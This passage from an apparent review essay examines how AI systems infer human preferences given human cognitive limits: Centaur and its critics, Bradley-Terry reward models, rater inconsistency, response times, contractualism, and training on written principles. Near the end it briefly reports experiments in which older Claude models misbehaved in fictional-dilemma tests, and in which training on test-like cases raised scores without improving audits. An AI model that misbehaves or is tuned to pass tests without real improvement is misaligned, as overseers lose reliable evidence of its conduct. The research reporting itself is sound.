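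Liu and Ding (2025) question what Centaur learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's real answers better than the psychologists' models did. Liu and Ding suspect that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

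Such patterns can't be the whole explanation. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then hid what people had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving only their choices and the format of the text. The models lost about 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. But only three of the fourteen predicted choices in new experiments better than the best model without this training, so an observer can't count on them to interpret unfamiliar behavior.

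Other critics object that Centaur has no human limits built in. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a 2025 commentary by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argues that the model lacks even the most basic constraints on human thought and behaves very implausibly after simple changes to a task. *Not Even Wrong*, by Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), adds that a real theory of the mind rules out some behavior. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce this pattern if it appeared in the training data.

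A predictor doesn't have to work like the thing it predicts. Musslick (2025), who also doubts that Centaur is an accurate model of cognition, gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. That is enough for a biologist who wants to know the shape, but the observer wants to know the reward function R in p(R) = π, and a model like Centaur learns only the policy π. The observer could use such a model to predict the woman's route to work as well as anyone could and still not know which road to recommend to her.

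An observer could try to turn Centaur into a planner. Many of the experiments tell people how many points they earn for each outcome, so he could change the points in the text and see which values make someone's choices most likely under the model. He would then be learning the planner from tasks with known rewards. This would work outside the laboratory only if people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue points in experiments.

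### The model behind chatbot training

Chatbot developers usually make a simpler assumption about people. From raters' comparisons, a *reward model* learns to score answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The reward model normally relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

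where r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes what can go wrong when developers combine the judgments of many raters. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. By the formula, each answer should then score ln 2, or 0.69, more than the next one around the circle, which is impossible. The best the reward model can do is give all three the same score, as if the raters had chosen at random. The apparent error in the combined data comes from disagreement between raters, so a better account of human limits wouldn't remove it.

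### Raters with no settled preference

Some of the error comes from the raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no preference to report, particularly on questions about values. In a classic study of public opinion, people asked the same political questions months apart often gave barely related answers. Other people form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and the wording of the question can change it. Raters must also answer even when they have no view, and time pressure encourages snap judgments.

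Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies in two collections of ratings leaned in particular directions instead of canceling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

They accept that many comparisons are easy and that raters probably have stable preferences about them. Inconsistent answers can also carry information. If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, she may have a genuine but weak preference for A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the strength of that preference is ln 3, or about 1.10 units. But she would also pick A about 75% of the time if she strongly preferred it, read carefully half the time and otherwise tossed a coin.

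They propose asking raters the same question again, rewording it and changing the order of the answers. These tests can detect a rater who answers at random, but not one who consistently uses a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer to save time. The 18.6% figure shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which raters the developers include, but not that the remaining raters were right.

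Being forced to choose can also make a person look less rational than she is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who can't compare two options, perhaps because each is good in a very different way. If she has to pick one, she may pick at random and choose differently next time, and an observer will mistake this for a limit on her thinking. They prove that a robot learning from a person with limited rationality must keep track of its uncertainty about what she wants, or it may stop deferring to her.

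### What response times can add

Developers could also record how long raters take to respond. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that this costs almost nothing and that psychologists have linked response times to the strength of preferences.

The usual account is the *diffusion model*. As a rater compares two answers, evidence builds up in her mind. It drifts toward the answer she prefers at a rate v, the gap in value between the two, but also moves about at random. She responds once the evidence for either answer reaches a threshold a. If P is how often she picks the answer she prefers and T is her average time, then

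ln(P / (1 − P)) = 2·a·v

T = (a / v) × (2P − 1)

The first equation is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2a. Her choices alone reveal only the product of a and v, so the observer still can't separate β from the gap in value. Her response time gives the ratio of a to v, which lets the observer work out both. Suppose two raters each pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time, one in two seconds and the other in eight. If the random movement is equally strong in both, the gap in value is 0.46 for the faster rater and 0.23 for the slower one. The slower rater prefers her answer half as strongly but waits for twice as much evidence.

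*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version of this model in which everyone has the same threshold. It reports a proof that a system can't always adapt to a new kind of person from a few of her choices alone, and shows that adding response times solves the problem.

Real response times are messier. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried to use them to measure how strong preferences were in MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons, but had difficulty, probably because the rating procedure was complicated. Agreement between raters was a better guide to preference strength.

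Researchers also disagree about what a slow answer means. In the diffusion model with a fixed threshold, a slow answer suggests that the two options are nearly equal. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if people use their minds efficiently, an observer should give more weight to decisions they made after longer thought. A rater may have taken a long time because she saw little difference between the answers or because she cared a lot about getting it right. To interpret her response time, the observer needs a model of how she decides when to stop thinking, so using response times relies more on assumptions about human limits than the standard method does.

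### Language models that expect people to be rational

Some methods use a language model for part of the observer's work. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict what people had chosen in nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had done.

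More capable models made this mistake more strongly. Newer models may have improved. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering still tend to maximize expected gains in their own choices unless told otherwise, but this doesn't show what they expect people to do.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models 47 cases in which someone had chosen one of several sets of objects, and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. People also tend to interpret others' choices as rational, although they are often irrational themselves.

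This result weakens the evidence that Evans et al. and Zhi-Xuan et al. drew from human judgments, because a system can agree almost perfectly with human judges and still share their mistakes. A developer who relies on a language model's judgment still relies on assumptions about human limits, because the model has learned its own, and they may be wrong.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

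Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences in the first place. They have several reasons:

- A preference says only that someone ranks one option above another. It doesn't say why, so it is a poor guide to what she would think of something new.
- People often build their preferences from their values and reasons when they have to choose, and these preferences can change.
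- Some values may have no common scale. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, and a reward function that has to give each a number will invent a ranking.
- When people disagree, adding up their preferences can hide the disagreement, as with the three raters.

They propose that the people an AI system affects should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its role, and that the system should follow those standards. An AI personal assistant, for example, would try to do what a good assistant does. They suggest modeling a person's decision in three stages: she evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides.

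The driver's case shows how a role could help. A system that optimizes its estimate of her preferences would keep her on the main road if that estimate were backward. A good human assistant would probably just mention the shortcut, without needing to know why she didn't take it. Mentioning it helps her if she had forgotten it and does little harm if she dislikes it.

But an assistant that listed every possible route each morning would use up the attention it was supposed to save, so it has to guess which options she has overlooked and which ones she would care about. That again requires a model of what she wants and how she thinks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource-rational models of people for this purpose, and they say that judging whether an action is helpful partly involves estimating someone's goals. The standards themselves also come from people with limited time and attention.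 Their proposal would make wrong inferences less harmful, but the assistant would still have to infer what people want.

### Approximating an agreement

*Contractualism* is the view in moral philosophy that people should act on rules everyone affected could agree to. In AI alignment, it would mean basing a system's decisions on agreements that people with different goals would endorse under the right conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that securing such agreements on a large scale takes a lot of time and resources, even for advanced AI. They propose that AI systems approximate the agreements with a set of heuristics, inspired by human thinking, that trade off accuracy against effort.

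This proposal applies computational limits first to the AI system. While a resource-rational model of the driver predicts how much thought she will give to her route, this proposal is about how much thought the system should give to finding out what people would agree to. For example, it might follow an existing rule when little is at stake and work through everyone's interests when a decision is important and unusual.

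Human limits matter again when the system has to predict what people would accept. The proposal concerns the agreements that *rational* parties would make, but the people the system can observe or ask have limited time and make mistakes. Someone still has to separate preferences from mistakes by deciding which objections reflect what people want and which reflect a misunderstanding. A rough answer may be enough if the parties would agree on the same rule either way.

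Rich and colleagues' objection to Gigerenzer's toolbox also applies to the heuristics, because choosing a good set of rules may itself be an intractable problem for the designers. This doesn't rule out the approach, since Levine and colleagues aim for an approximation, but they need evidence that the heuristics work well in the situations AI systems will face.

### Training on written principles

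Developers can also write down how they want a system to behave and train it on the text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

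This suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior can generalize to new situations better than training it on similar examples. The main advantage for preference inference is that nobody has to work out the principles from people's choices. If the constitution says Claude should be honest, a developer doesn't need a model of human planning to discover that Anthropic wants honesty.

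The people who write such a document still have limited minds. They can take weeks over a sentence that a rater would judge in a minute, which is a good reason to trust the document more than the rater's judgment. But they can't foresee every situation, and when two principles conflict in a case they never considered, the system has to guess what they would have wanted.

A principle such as "help the user" also does not specify what the user wants. The experiments measured whether the models behaved well, not whether they correctly inferred what users wanted. A model could follow its principles and still recommend the main road every morning because it had wrongly inferred why the driver usually takes it.
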